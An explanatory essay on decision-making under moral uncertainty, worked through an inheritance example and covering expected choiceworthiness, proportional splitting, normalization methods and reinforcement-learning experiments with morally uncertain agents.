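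Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes investors who weight bonds and stocks by the number of funds offered in each. When a provider happens to offer four bond funds and one stock fund, investors often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while otherwise similar investors offered one bond fund and four stock funds often put in only a fifth. This looks like an irrational response to uncertainty about returns, since the number of funds on a list is no evidence about how bonds will perform.

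College is a compromise on either reading, but for different reasons. If the weights are credences, it is insurance against error. Ana gives up 2 points if the Carer is right, and in return she avoids scoring 0 if the Scholar is right. She would not need the insurance if she knew which version was right. College's score of 0 for the Stranger is not a serious objection on this reading, because people often leave unlikely losses uninsured. If the weights are shares of influence, College is a settlement between claimants, and the Stranger's 0 is harder to accept. Someone with a tenth of the influence over a decision would expect to get something for it, such as a tenth of the money or the last word in one decision out of ten. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, draw a similar contrast between optimal gambles and optimal compromises, and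 find compromise the more attractive aim when the uncertainty is moral.

### The price of an answer

Suppose the executor of the estate offers Ana a delay long enough to find out which version she should follow. Suppose also, for now, that every version gives its favourite option 10, including the Stranger, whose score of 1,000 for the Project would otherwise dominate the calculation. If Ana chooses today, her best option is College, with an expected score of 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. The expected scores for Care, Library and the Project are 5, 4 and 1. If she finds out first, she can choose the right version's favourite and score 10. Finding out is therefore worth up to 10 − 7.2 = 2.8 points, and she should accept any delay that lowers her score by less than that.

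A partial answer would give Ana part of the benefit of a full one. If she could learn only whether to heed the Stranger, she would switch to the Project if the answer was yes and stay with College if it was no. She would average 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, which is 1 point more than she would average by choosing College without the answer. Learning only whether to heed the Carer would gain her 1.8 points. If the answer was yes, she would choose Care and score 10. If it was no, her credences would become 0.8 in the Scholar and 0.2 in the Stranger, so she would choose Library and average 8. Even fallible advice would help. If an adviser picked out the right version four times in five and Ana always followed the advice, she would average 8, which is 0.8 more than College gives her.

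If the weights are only shares of influence, no version is right, so Ana could not find out which one is even if the executor offered her a century. She also could not find an answer if 0.5 were simply the known chance that a hypothetical ten years of reflection would have produced the Carer. Other information could still be useful, such as learning that College would close within a decade or discovering a fifth use for the money that the Carer and the Scholar both preferred. She would want that information about the options whether the weights were credences or shares.

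### Where the numbers could come from

Ana could weight each version by the chance that reflection would turn her into it. If she is about to spend ten years reflecting and has a 0.5 chance of becoming the Carer, her credence that she will become the Carer should be 0.5. But her credence that she should heed the Carer can be different. Similarly, a student with a 90% chance of leaving university a cynic doesn't have to be 90% confident that cynics are right.

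She could instead count simulated lives. Muehlhauser and Williamson propose a parliament whose members come from many simulations of one person, which start at different times and follow different paths. Suppose 1,000 simulated Anas include 500 Carers, 400 Scholars and 100 Strangers. These frequencies match the weights in her table, but they depend on which starting times and paths the simulation covered. Muehlhauser and Williamson also warn that if most of the lives open to a person would drive them insane, choosing members at random might lead to "a vote by the mad". If 900 of the 1,000 simulated Anas had gone mad, Ana would not become 90% confident that she should do what they wanted.

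To turn a frequency into a credence, Ana needs a further premise about which paths have authority. If she thinks that exactly one of the 1,000 paths has it, and she has no reason to trust any path more than another, her credence in the Carer should be 500/1,000, or 0.5. If she instead thinks that the most common result always has authority, her credence in the Carer should be 1.

Or suppose that 800 of the paths last ten years and end in 500 Carers and 300 Scholars, while the other 200 last for centuries and end in 100 Scholars and 100 Strangers. Ana thinks it equally likely that authority belongs to the shorter kind of reflection and to the longer kind, and within each kind she trusts all the paths equally. Her credences are then:

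- Carer: 0.5 × 500/800 ≈ 0.31
- Scholar: 0.5 × 300/800 + 0.5 × 100/200 ≈ 0.44
- Stranger: 0.5 × 100/200 = 0.25

The Scholar has overtaken the Carer and the Stranger's weight has more than doubled, although the simulated lives are exactly the same.

Closeness to the present Ana is a more natural basis for shares than for credences. She might give the Carer more say than the Stranger because she recognizes herself in the Carer, much as people feel they owe more to their friends than to people they have never met. To support a credence, closeness would have to be a sign of reliability, which it could be if every step of reflection risks a mistake that later steps build on. With a 1% risk at each step, the chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. But longer reflection also gives a person more opportunities to catch mistakes, so it isn't obvious whether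 distance should count for or against a version.

Ana's trust in the procedure behind each version looks like the best basis for a credence, but "trust" can mean two things. A patient who trusts a surgeon believes the operation will go well, and may be wrong. Someone who trusts a friend to choose the restaurant may only have decided to let the friend choose. If some procedure has authority, Ana's trust can be like the patient's, and 0.5 can be a credence. If none does, she can only decide how far to defer to each version, and 0.5 is a share of influence.

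### Dividing the money in proportion

Lloyd's main example is J, a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has a credence of 0.6 in a moral theory that favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that favours protecting future generations from climate change. She knows exactly what her money would do in either case. Lloyd thinks it would be appropriate for her to give 60% to health and 40% to climate.

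Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) gives a different result. Suppose that, on each theory, a dollar for its own cause is five times as good as a dollar for the other. If J gives h% of her money to health, her giving scores 5h + (100 − h) = 100 + 4h on the health theory and h + 5(100 − h) = 500 − 4h on the climate theory. Weighting these scores by her credences gives 260 + 0.8h. This rises with h, so under MEC J should give everything to health, for a score of 340. The 60/40 split scores only 308. If her credence in the health theory were 0.51 and fell to 0.49, her entire budget would move to climate.

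Kaczmarek and colleagues share Lloyd's intuition and note that some philanthropists already seem to be distributing billions of dollars in roughly this way. But the investors with lists of funds also divided their money by a simple rule, which looked like a bias. Lloyd replies that his intuition about J survives reflection much better than any intuition he has for splitting under factual uncertainty. He also argues that moral and factual uncertainty differ in ways that matter.

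Under factual uncertainty, every outcome can normally be measured on the same scale, such as dollars won or lost at a casino, but Lloyd holds that different moral theories share no scale. Ana has the same problem even if her uncertainty is factual, because she has no exchange rate between her versions' points.

Lloyd also appeals to the law of large numbers. Someone who bets on a die repeatedly can expect good and bad luck to even out, so maximizing the average pays off in the long run. Moral mistakes don't even out, because a theory that is right about one choice is right about every choice of exactly the same type. This is true, but it is also true of a lot of factual uncertainty. If a new drug works either for everyone or for no one, a doctor who prescribes it a thousand times will be right every time or wrong every time. Few people would conclude that she should give it to a fraction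 of her patients equal to her credence that it works.

Lloyd's other argument starts from the premise that moral theories disagree about how cautious to be when the facts are uncertain. If we should treat moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty, then someone who doesn't know how cautious to be about facts doesn't know how cautious to be about moral theories either. They then face the same doubt about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. Lloyd escapes the regress by rejecting the analogy, so that a person can be certain of Lloyd's rule whatever they think about factual risk. But a defender of MEC could do much the same by building a fixed attitude to risk into MEC.

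MacAskill and colleagues defend the analogy by arguing that MEC should be the standard response to moral uncertainty because maximizing expected utility is the standard response to factual uncertainty. J's figures support their case. Each percentage point of her money that she moves from health to climate lowers the expected score by 0.8, with no clear benefit. Splitting the money guarantees that at least 40% of it goes to the wrong cause.

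MEC can favour a split when returns diminish. If each theory assigned value only to its own cause, and every doubling of J's gift to either cause were worth the same on a common scale, the best division would be exactly 60/40. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist but regard the agreement as a coincidence. They don't consider their objections to MEC fatal.

The reply from MacAskill and colleagues seems decisive if J's 0.6 is purely a credence and her two theories share a scale. Proportional division makes more sense if the theories have something like a claim on her money. Lloyd encourages this view by comparing moral uncertainty to being pulled in several directions by different parts of oneself. In his model, each theory has a representative who owns a portion of the money and can spend it or make deals with the others.

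The deals are necessary because strictly dividing resources between theories can be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor, Jane, who is equally torn between a theory on which creating more happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is bad. If she gives half her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two gifts cancel out, even though giving money for bed nets would have been good on both theories.

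Even so, each representative's share always equals the person's current credence in her theory. If the person largely gives up a theory, its representative also loses most of what earlier deals promised her, because Lloyd doesn't want the "dead hand" of past credences to govern anyone. Finding out which theory is right therefore still has value. Each representative is certain that her own theory is true, so she expects that an infallible oracle would confirm it and she would get all the money.

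This works for Ana too, although she can't divide her inheritance. For indivisible choices Lloyd proposes a lottery, which would give the Carer a 50% chance of deciding, the Scholar 40% and the Stranger 10%. Before the draw, the Carer and the Scholar would both gain by agreeing to choose College if either of them won. Each would then expect 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 points, instead of 5 for the Carer and 4 for the Scholar. If every version's favourite scores 10, the Carer and the Scholar would each give up as much as 10 − 7.2 = 2.8 points to consult the oracle. The Stranger, who expects only 1 point from the lottery, would give up more. So all three would agree to give up any amount below 2.8 points, the same limit that Ana reached by treating the weights as credences. Treating the weights as shares of influence therefore rules out giving up points to consult the oracle only when the shares aren't based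 on credences.

Many people will dislike leaving such a decision to chance. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone with a 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. A lottery would give this person a 10% chance of having to do it. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. As an alternative, they suggest letting the representatives bargain as if there were going to be a lottery, and then choosing the option that would have been most likely to win.

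### Weights that change from option to option

So far each version has had one weight for the whole decision. Szabo and Modgil let a moral theory's weight depend on which option it is judging. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital has time to save only one of two rooms, one containing scarce insulin and the other an unconscious patient. The robot can't reliably predict how many lives the insulin would save, so Szabo and Modgil reduce a theory's weight wherever its verdict depends on such predictions.

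For each option, they multiply the credence in each theory by a factor between 0 and 1, then rescale the results to add up to 1. In another version, they take the smaller of the credence and the factor instead of multiplying them, then rescale. They then calculate each option's average score using that option's own weights, and rank the options by these averages.

This can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory scores option b above option a, the overall ranking must also put b above a. Szabo and Modgil prove that a ranking rule and a method of adjusting credences will jointly violate the principle if they meet two conditions:

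- **Inter-theoretic responsiveness.** Take any set of theories and any options a and b. If some theory gives a a higher score than some theory gives b, then there are weights, which may differ between options, that make the rule rank a above b.
- **Context surjectivity.** For any options and any starting credences, some context would make the method produce any set of option-by-option weights.

The proof uses theories that all score b above a, chosen so that one theory's score for a is higher than another theory's score for b. The responsiveness condition guarantees that some weights rank a above b, and the surjectivity condition guarantees that some context produces those weights. MEC meets the responsiveness condition, and both of the paper's methods meet the surjectivity condition. The theorem shows only that violations are possible. They can't happen under ordinary MEC because it uses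 the same weights for every option, so an option that scores higher on every theory also has a higher average.

In their example of a violation, the robot is unsure between act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which applies rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere. The two-level theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient but not the insulin. Its verdict on the right room keeps a factor of 1, and the other three verdicts, which depend on calculation, get 0.1.

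| Theory | Starting credence | Left room: score | Left room: weight | Right room: score | Right room: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |

Both theories prefer the left room, but it averages 2.2 and the right room averages 2.61, so the robot goes right.

Szabo and Modgil argue that this isn't necessarily a fault, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups disappears or reverses in the combined figures. They cite the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, although four of its six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. The comparison explains the arithmetic well, but it doesn't make the robot's choice reasonable.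 Applicants to different departments face different odds, whereas the robot's choice of room doesn't affect which moral theory is true. If the left room is better under both theories, the robot has no moral uncertainty about which room is better.

The ranking of the two rooms reverses because act utilitarianism, which gives the right room 0, loses most of its weight in that room's average. Without the adjustment, that average would be only 1.2. The robot's doubts about the insulin don't explain the reversal. Both theories' verdicts on the left room get the same factor of 0.1, so rescaling restores the original weights and the average stays at 2.2.

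If Ana's 0.5 is her credence that she should heed the Carer, it should be the same whichever option she is considering. If she doubts the Carer's forecast of what College would achieve, she should change the Carer's score for College, not the 0.5. If the 0.5 is a share of influence, it can vary between options, and she might reasonably give the Carer more say over hospitals than over libraries. But that policy would be hard to call fair if it led her to choose something that every version of her thought was worse than an available alternative.

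## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness across versions

If each version keeps the same weight for every option, as in ordinary MEC, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is:

EC(A) = P(V₁) × CW₁(A) + P(V₂) × CW₂(A) + … + P(Vₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Here P(V₁) is the credence in the first version and CW₁(A) is that version's score for A. With the scores in Ana's original table, the totals are:

- Care: 0.5 × 10 = 5
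- Library: 0.4 × 10 = 4
- Project: 0.1 × 1000 = 100
- College: 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.2

Under MEC, Ana should put her whole inheritance into the Project, although she is 90% confident that she shouldn't heed the only version of herself who wants it. It is troubling that a version she probably shouldn't heed can decide the matter alone. But the result also depends on the number 1,000, and perhaps nothing in the Stranger's preferences supports that number over any other.

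### The case for averaging

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, counts it as an advantage of MEC that it treats moral risks the way people treat ordinary ones. People wear seatbelts without expecting to crash, because a crash would matter far more than a little discomfort. Similarly, if you think eating meat is probably fine but might be severely wrong, it seems sensible to give up a slightly tastier meal. He also describes a lottery winner with a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view, on which a malaria charity scores 1,000 and the winner's family 10, and 0.6 in a family-centred view, on which they score 40 and 60. The charity's expected score is 424 and the family's is 40, so MEC favours the charity even though the winner thinks the family-centred view is more likely.

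MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be arbitrary to use this way of deciding only for factual questions. People can be unsure about contingent or necessary matters, about biology or other subjects, and nobody thinks that each kind of question needs its own decision theory. Anyone who thinks that moral questions need one has to explain why.

One explanation might be that moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. It may or may not rain tomorrow, but no chance process makes utilitarianism true 40% of the time. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a bet that pays $1 if the 1,000th decimal digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been different either, but anyone who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 and be willing to pay up to 10 cents for the bet.

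They also describe Sophie, who is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether she is missing a fact about what chickens experience or a moral truth about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, it might be very important for her to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre.

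Both arguments apply to Ana. If she doesn't know which procedure has authority, she is like someone who doesn't know the digit. If she can't tell whether she is unsure about that or about where her reflection would lead, Sophie's case suggests that she needn't find out first. But if no procedure has authority, there is no correct one for her to be wrong about, so the analogy with the digit gives her no reason to average.

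Some philosophers reject plain averaging even for factual questions. Lara Buchak's theory lets a cautious person give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. MacAskill and colleagues can accept this, because their main claim is that people should handle moral uncertainty with whatever rule is right for factual uncertainty. A cautious rule of this kind could still rank the Project above College for Ana. In one simple form, a person squares the chance of getting more than the worst outcome, so 0.1 counts as 0.01 and 0.9 as 0.81. The Project then scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and College scores 0.81 × 8 = 6.48.

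Another objection is that MEC demands too much. Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries are obliged to give a large part of their income to the very poor. Most people should give his argument some credence, and everyone agrees that giving is permissible, so MEC seems to require it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an implausibly demanding conclusion is a reason to have less credence in Singer's view, and that using it against MEC as well would count it twice. They add that if Singer is wrong, a person has some reason to spend the money on themselves. On their rough estimate, someone with a credence of at least 10% in his conclusion should give $3,200, which was then about the cost of saving a child's life, while someone with a credence below 1% may keep it. Ana could make the same reply if one of her versions wanted her to give up everything she enjoys. If that demand makes her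 doubt the version, she should lower her credence in it and keep using MEC.

### A zero and a unit for each version

The Carer scores Library at 0, College at 8 and Care at 10, so the step from Library to College is four times as large as the step from College to Care. Scores of 100, 500 and 600 would represent the same preferences. Such scores form an interval scale, as temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit do. We can multiply them all by any positive number k and add any number c without changing what they represent.

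Changing the zero point of a version's scale doesn't affect the ranking. If we add 100 to all the Carer's scores, for example, every option's total rises by 50. But changing the unit can change which option Ana should choose. If we write the Stranger's scores as 50 and 0 instead of 1,000 and 0, the Project's total falls to 5 and she should choose College. The two options tie when the Stranger's higher score is 72, because 0.1 × 72 = 7.2, which is College's total.

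The Stranger likes the Project best and is indifferent between the other three uses. Scores of 1 and 0 would express these preferences as well as 1,000 and 0, so her preferences don't determine which number to use. Her stakes are enormous only if we provisionally assume that the versions share a scale.

Economists have long faced the same problem when comparing different people's preferences. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. Their preferences alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's choice matters twice as much to her as Bob's does to him.

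Mistakes about the exchange rate don't always matter. If we set the Project aside and count one of the Scholar's points as m of the Carer's, Care totals 5, Library 4m and College 4 + 3.2m, so College wins whenever m is between about 0.31 and 5. Ana could be wrong by a factor of three in one direction, or nearly five in the other, and still choose correctly. An option that two versions like is fairly safe from errors of scale, but the Project isn't, because all of its support comes from one version.

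Makins separates this missing exchange rate from a second problem, that moral theories may not measure the same kind of thing. A violated right and a lost pleasure, for example, may not be amounts of any common quantity. Ana seems to avoid this second problem, since each version's scores measure how strongly that version wants her to do something. But Alice's and Bob's preferences are also the same kind of thing, and they still aren't easy to compare.

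Jennifer Rose Carr has proposed doing without theories and dividing credence among narrower normative hypotheses. Ana might set aside her versions and ask how much nursing matters compared with scholarship. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a year of nursing is worth two years of scholarship and that it is worth half a year. Measured in years of scholarship, a year of nursing is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 on average, so nursing seems to matter more. But if she measures in years of nursing, a year of scholarship is also worth 1.25 on average, so scholarship seems to matter more. Ana has to decide which of the two keeps the same value across her hypotheses, and she can't work that out from the hypotheses themselves. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues that Carr's method still faces the problem of justifying comparisons but can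 be made to work.

### Giving every version the same spread

If the versions' preferences don't come with a common scale, Ana can impose one. Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization, which treats each moral theory's best available option as equally right and its worst as equally wrong. Ana divides each version's scores by the gap between its highest and lowest, so every version's favourite scores 1. The gap is 10 for the Carer and the Scholar and 1,000 for the Stranger.

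She could instead divide by the standard deviation, which measures how far a version's scores typically lie from their average. The Carer's scores of 10, 0, 0 and 8 average 4.5. The variance is the average of their squared distances from 4.5 (30.25, 20.25, 20.25 and 12.25), which is 20.75. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 4.56. The Scholar's is the same, and the Stranger's is about 433. This division gives every version's scores a variance of 1, so philosophers call the method variance normalization.

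| Scores used | Care | Library | Project | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original table | 5 | 4 | 100 | 7.2 |
| Divided by the range | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 1.58 |

The rows use different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. On the original scores, the Project scores almost 14 times as high as College. With either normalization, College ranks first and the Project last.

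Neither method works if a version can only rank the options. Some moral views have this limit. Makins points out, for example, that the Ten Commandments don't come with degrees of wrongness. For such cases MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, under which a version's score for an option is the number of options it ranks lower minus the number it ranks higher. Weighting these scores by Ana's credences and adding them up gives College 0.8, Care 0.6, Library 0.1 and the Project −1.5, so College wins again, but narrowly.

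### Equal say

Range and variance normalization give the same answer about Ana's inheritance, but they can give very different answers in other cases. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge such methods by a principle of equal say, which holds that two theories with equal credence should in some sense have equal influence over decisions.

This already counts against some simple methods, such as dividing each theory's scores by the gap between its best score and its average score. Imagine a theory on which most options are about equally good and a few are terrible, and a second theory that reverses the sign of every score. Giving the two equal say presumably requires scaling both by the same amount. But the first theory's average is close to its best, so this method divides its scores by a small number and gives it far more influence than the second.

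Range normalization treats these two theories alike but goes wrong elsewhere. Suppose someone has a 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong and a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Range normalization makes lying as bad on the first theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the second. Under range normalization, this person therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save their family, even if their credence in the absolute rule were only 0.000001%. The absolutist theory has this much influence because it places almost every option at one end of its scale or the other, while hardly any real choice comes near the ends of the utilitarian scale. Variance normalization reduces the absolutist theory's advantage because it uses all the scores, not only the two extremes.

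Two more formal arguments also support variance. The first treats a version's scores as the coordinates of a point, with one dimension for each option, so the Carer is at (10, 0, 0, 8). A version that was indifferent between all four options would have four equal coordinates and no influence on the decision, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest measuring a version's influence by its distance from the nearest such point. For the Carer, that point is (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5), which is √83, or about 9.1, away. The Stranger's distance is about 866, so dividing her scores by about 95 makes the two distances equal. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal standard deviations.

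The result depends on how we measure distance. If we take the largest gap along any coordinate, the same argument supports range normalization. If we add up the gaps along all coordinates, it supports dividing by the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find ordinary straight-line distance the most natural, since it treats all directions alike, but concede it isn't obviously right.

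The second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we have no idea how credence will be divided among the theories, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one of them. This can change the choice between options A and B only if the two were nearly tied. The larger the difference between the theory's scores for A and B, the wider the gap the added credence can overturn, so the chance of changing the choice is proportional to that difference. The gain from the change, as measured by the theory, is also that difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the difference, and the average squared difference between pairs of options is proportional to the variance. If we counted only the chance of changing the choice, the argument would support dividing by the average difference between pairs instead.

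Together these are good arguments that variance is the best measure of influence, but they don't establish that influence ought to be equal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the natural objection that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, and that if little is at stake on some theory, we should represent it that way. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say is any guide to how theories really compare, but they agree that it could stop high-stakes theories from having too much sway and provide a common scale where no real comparison exists.

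Equal say fits Ana's case best if her weights are shares of influence, because a version with a tenth of the influence shouldn't get more by using bigger numbers. If her weights are credences and she somehow knew that the Project mattered to the Stranger a hundred times as much as Care matters to the Carer, normalizing would discard that knowledge. Without such knowledge, an even-handed scale is a reasonable place to start.

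### Axioms for an agent unsure of its own values

Stuart Armstrong has studied a form of this problem very close to Ana's, in which a single agent is unsure of its own utility function, the numerical measure of what it wants. A lone agent has nobody to threaten or bluff, so Armstrong can set aside the complications of bargaining. He also assumes that the agent never gets evidence about which utility function is right.

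He begins with some basic requirements. If two utility functions assign the same values to every strategy the agent could follow, they count as one. The result should change smoothly as the probabilities change, and it shouldn't depend on how anyone labels the strategies. The agent should rescale each utility function separately and then add them together in proportion to their probabilities. Range and variance normalization both meet these requirements, so Armstrong adds four more that can tell such methods apart:

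- Reflection: turning a utility function upside down turns its rescaled version upside down and changes nothing else.
- Cloning: listing the same strategy twice makes no difference.
- Weak irrelevance: suppose the agent is about to observe one of two things, and the difference between them has no bearing on any of its possible utility functions. Ruling one of them out makes no difference.
- Strong irrelevance: this remains true if the agent might have observed some third thing instead.

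| What the scores are divided by | Reflection | Cloning | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best minus average | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average minus worst | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average difference between pairs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Standard deviation | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only range normalization satisfies all of them, though Armstrong calls it crude. Normalizing by standard deviation fails the cloning axiom because the standard deviation depends on the number of options of each kind. If Ana's lawyer listed the Project twice, once for each of two possible sites, its normalized total would fall from 0.23 to 0.20.

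A coin toss shows how the irrelevance axioms work. Suppose Ana will see a fair coin land before she decides, and no version of her cares how it lands. She now has 16 strategies instead of four, because she can plan one use of the money for heads and another for tails. This halves the variance of every version's scores, so their relative weights don't change, and variance normalization passes the weak test. But suppose someone will toss the coin only if the estate's tax bill is small, and a large bill would matter much more to some versions than to others. The coin now reduces the versions' variances by different proportions, so their relative weights change even though none of them cares about the coin.

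So these axioms favour range normalization, and the arguments from equal say favour variance normalization. Variance normalization's failure to satisfy the cloning axiom is less serious than it looks, because Ana could weight each option before calculating the variance and split the Project's weight between its two sites. Range normalization's treatment of a lie as equal to ten billion lives of agony is harder to excuse. Neither method is clearly better in every respect, and both have another weakness.

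### The list of options and the date

Suppose Ana's lawyer mentions a fifth use for the money, buying the town's only hospice and turning it into a car park. The Carer scores this at −90, and the Scholar and the Stranger both give it 0. No version wants it, but the Carer's scores now run from −90 to 10, so range normalization divides them by 100 instead of 10. Care's total falls to 0.05 and College's to 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.36, while Library stays at 0.4, so Ana should now choose Library. Variance normalization gives the same result, with about 0.90 for Library and 0.82 for College, so under either method anyone who could add bad options to the list could change her decision.

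Normalizing separately for each decision can also make choices cyclic, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove with three options and three theories. Suppose you have a credence of 0.4 in a theory that ranks C first, B second and A third, 0.3 in one that ranks them A, C, B, and 0.3 in one that ranks them B, A, C. When only two options are available, normalization gives every theory the same gap between them. So B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4.

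They therefore prefer to normalize once, over all the decisions a person might face. They call this the broad approach, and normalizing afresh for each decision the narrow approach. The broad approach also allows a decision to matter more on one theory than on another. Whether to tell a lie might be a minor matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a follower of Kant, but narrow normalization always gives the decision equal stakes on both theories. On the broad approach, adding the car park to Ana's list of options couldn't by itself reverse her decision, because the scale would already take options like it into account.

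The drawback is that Ana would have to know roughly where each use of the money falls among all the options she might ever face. She might manage this for the Carer, but hardly for the Stranger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty with their method because they aim to define the correct choice, not to provide a practical procedure.

The broad approach also needs some measure of how likely each decision is. If Ana used her current beliefs, the scale would shift whenever she learned something, and she might choose an option knowing she would regret it once she had chosen it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using her fundamental prior, roughly the credence she would have before any evidence. This prior never changes, but it is unclear how anyone would find out what it is.

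Armstrong gives a simpler version of the timing problem. Suppose tomorrow will settle almost everything one version cares about, and after that, nothing Ana does can change its score by more than one ten-billionth. Another version wants her to do the same thing every day for ten years. If she normalizes today, tomorrow takes up nearly all of the first version's scale. If she waits two days, normalizing will magnify the tiny differences that remain until they count as much as the ten years. Armstrong would have her normalize once and keep the result. He accepts his critics' reply that she would almost certainly come to regret this, since he thinks the same is true of any method based on differences in future expected value.

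The scale can also depend on a person's resources. Suppose the Stranger's score rises by one point for every pound Ana spends on the Project, while the Scholar is content with a single library. If Ana were ten times richer, the Stranger's range would be ten times wider, and after range normalization each pound spent on the Project would count for a tenth as much. Two people with the same versions could weigh them differently just because one had more money.

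### Experiments with learning agents

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulties when they tried to build moral uncertainty into machines. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) placed agents that learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward in small grid worlds based on trolley problems, where an agent may have to harm one person to save several. An agent can follow MEC if its reward at each step is the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores. They noted that this sum depends on the units each theory uses. If one theory counts in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight.

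Ecoffet and Lehman tried two alternatives. In Nash voting, each theory gets the same number of votes, which it casts for or against actions during an episode, and its votes count in proportion to its credence. This needs no common scale, but theories vote tactically. A theory that only slightly prefers one action to another may put all its votes behind the one it prefers, so an action that is no theory's favourite can't win. Ana could never choose College this way. Theories also have no reason to hold back votes in an episode where little is at stake for them. Ecoffet and Lehman often found it hard to reach a stable outcome.

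Their other method, variance voting, calculates each theory's votes directly from its scores, so tactics play no part. It divides the scores by a standard deviation based on the average variance over all the situations the agent encounters. A theory can therefore have more influence in a situation where more is at stake for it, as on the broad approach. But adding an irrelevant option affected variance voting more than Nash voting, much as the car park affected Ana's decision. Some trouble of this kind is unavoidable, because Kenneth Arrow proved that a single voter decides everything in any voting system that involves no chance, never chooses an action that everyone ranks below another, and always ignores irrelevant options.

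The experiments were small demonstrations in which the designers set the credences in advance. They showed that uncertainty can restrain the extreme behaviour that comes from following a single theory, and made some of the philosophers' problems concrete. Later work in the same direction includes *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), which describes agents that plan while unsure of both the outcomes of their actions and which moral theory is right, though so far only with simple theories. Szabo and Modgil also cite the grid-world experiments.

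### Whether one person's versions are easier to compare

Unlike rival moral theories, Ana's versions have a common origin. The Carer and the Scholar both developed from the present Ana, and some of her concerns may have survived both kinds of reflection unchanged. Suppose both versions still love her mother. The Carer would give up Care for two more years of her mother's life, and the Scholar would give up Library for four. If each of those years matters equally to both, then Library matters twice as much to the Scholar as Care does to the Carer. Then m is 2, and College still wins with 10.4, against 8 for Library and 5 for Care.

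Moral theories sometimes overlap in this way too, but the result can depend on where we line them up. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which divides the sum by the number of people. If we assume that they agree about worlds with only one person, then in a world of billions far more is at stake on the total view, and it determines our choice almost every time, even if we have little credence in it. If we assume instead that they agree about worlds of 10^100 people, the average view determines our choice almost every time. Ana could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If she lines up the Carer and the Scholar by their love of music and finds that m is 8, she should choose Library.

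We also can't check that a concern has come through unchanged. The Scholar could love Ana's mother half as much as the Carer does and be no keener on Library than the Carer is on Care, and her trade-offs would look exactly the same. A common origin makes some rates more plausible than others, because a few years of reading probably won't halve all of someone's old attachments. But that is an assumption about how people change, and it becomes less reliable the longer the extrapolation.

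The present Ana could also make the comparison herself. Makins thinks you should ask how much you would want an option supposing that a theory is true, and that MEC goes wrong by asking how much value the theory assigns to the option. You then weight these "suppositional desires" by your credences and add them up, as in MEC. Since all the desires belong to one person, they already share a scale. Ana would ask how much she wants her money to go to College supposing that she should heed the Carer, and how much she wants it to go to the Project supposing that she should heed the Stranger.

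Richard Bradley has argued that comparisons like this last one are confused, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things, not part of what we evaluate. On his view, we can compare two options only from the same standpoint. Makins answers that we routinely compare beliefs across different suppositions. For example, it makes sense to ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive skin test. This seems right, and it would be surprising if desires were entirely different.

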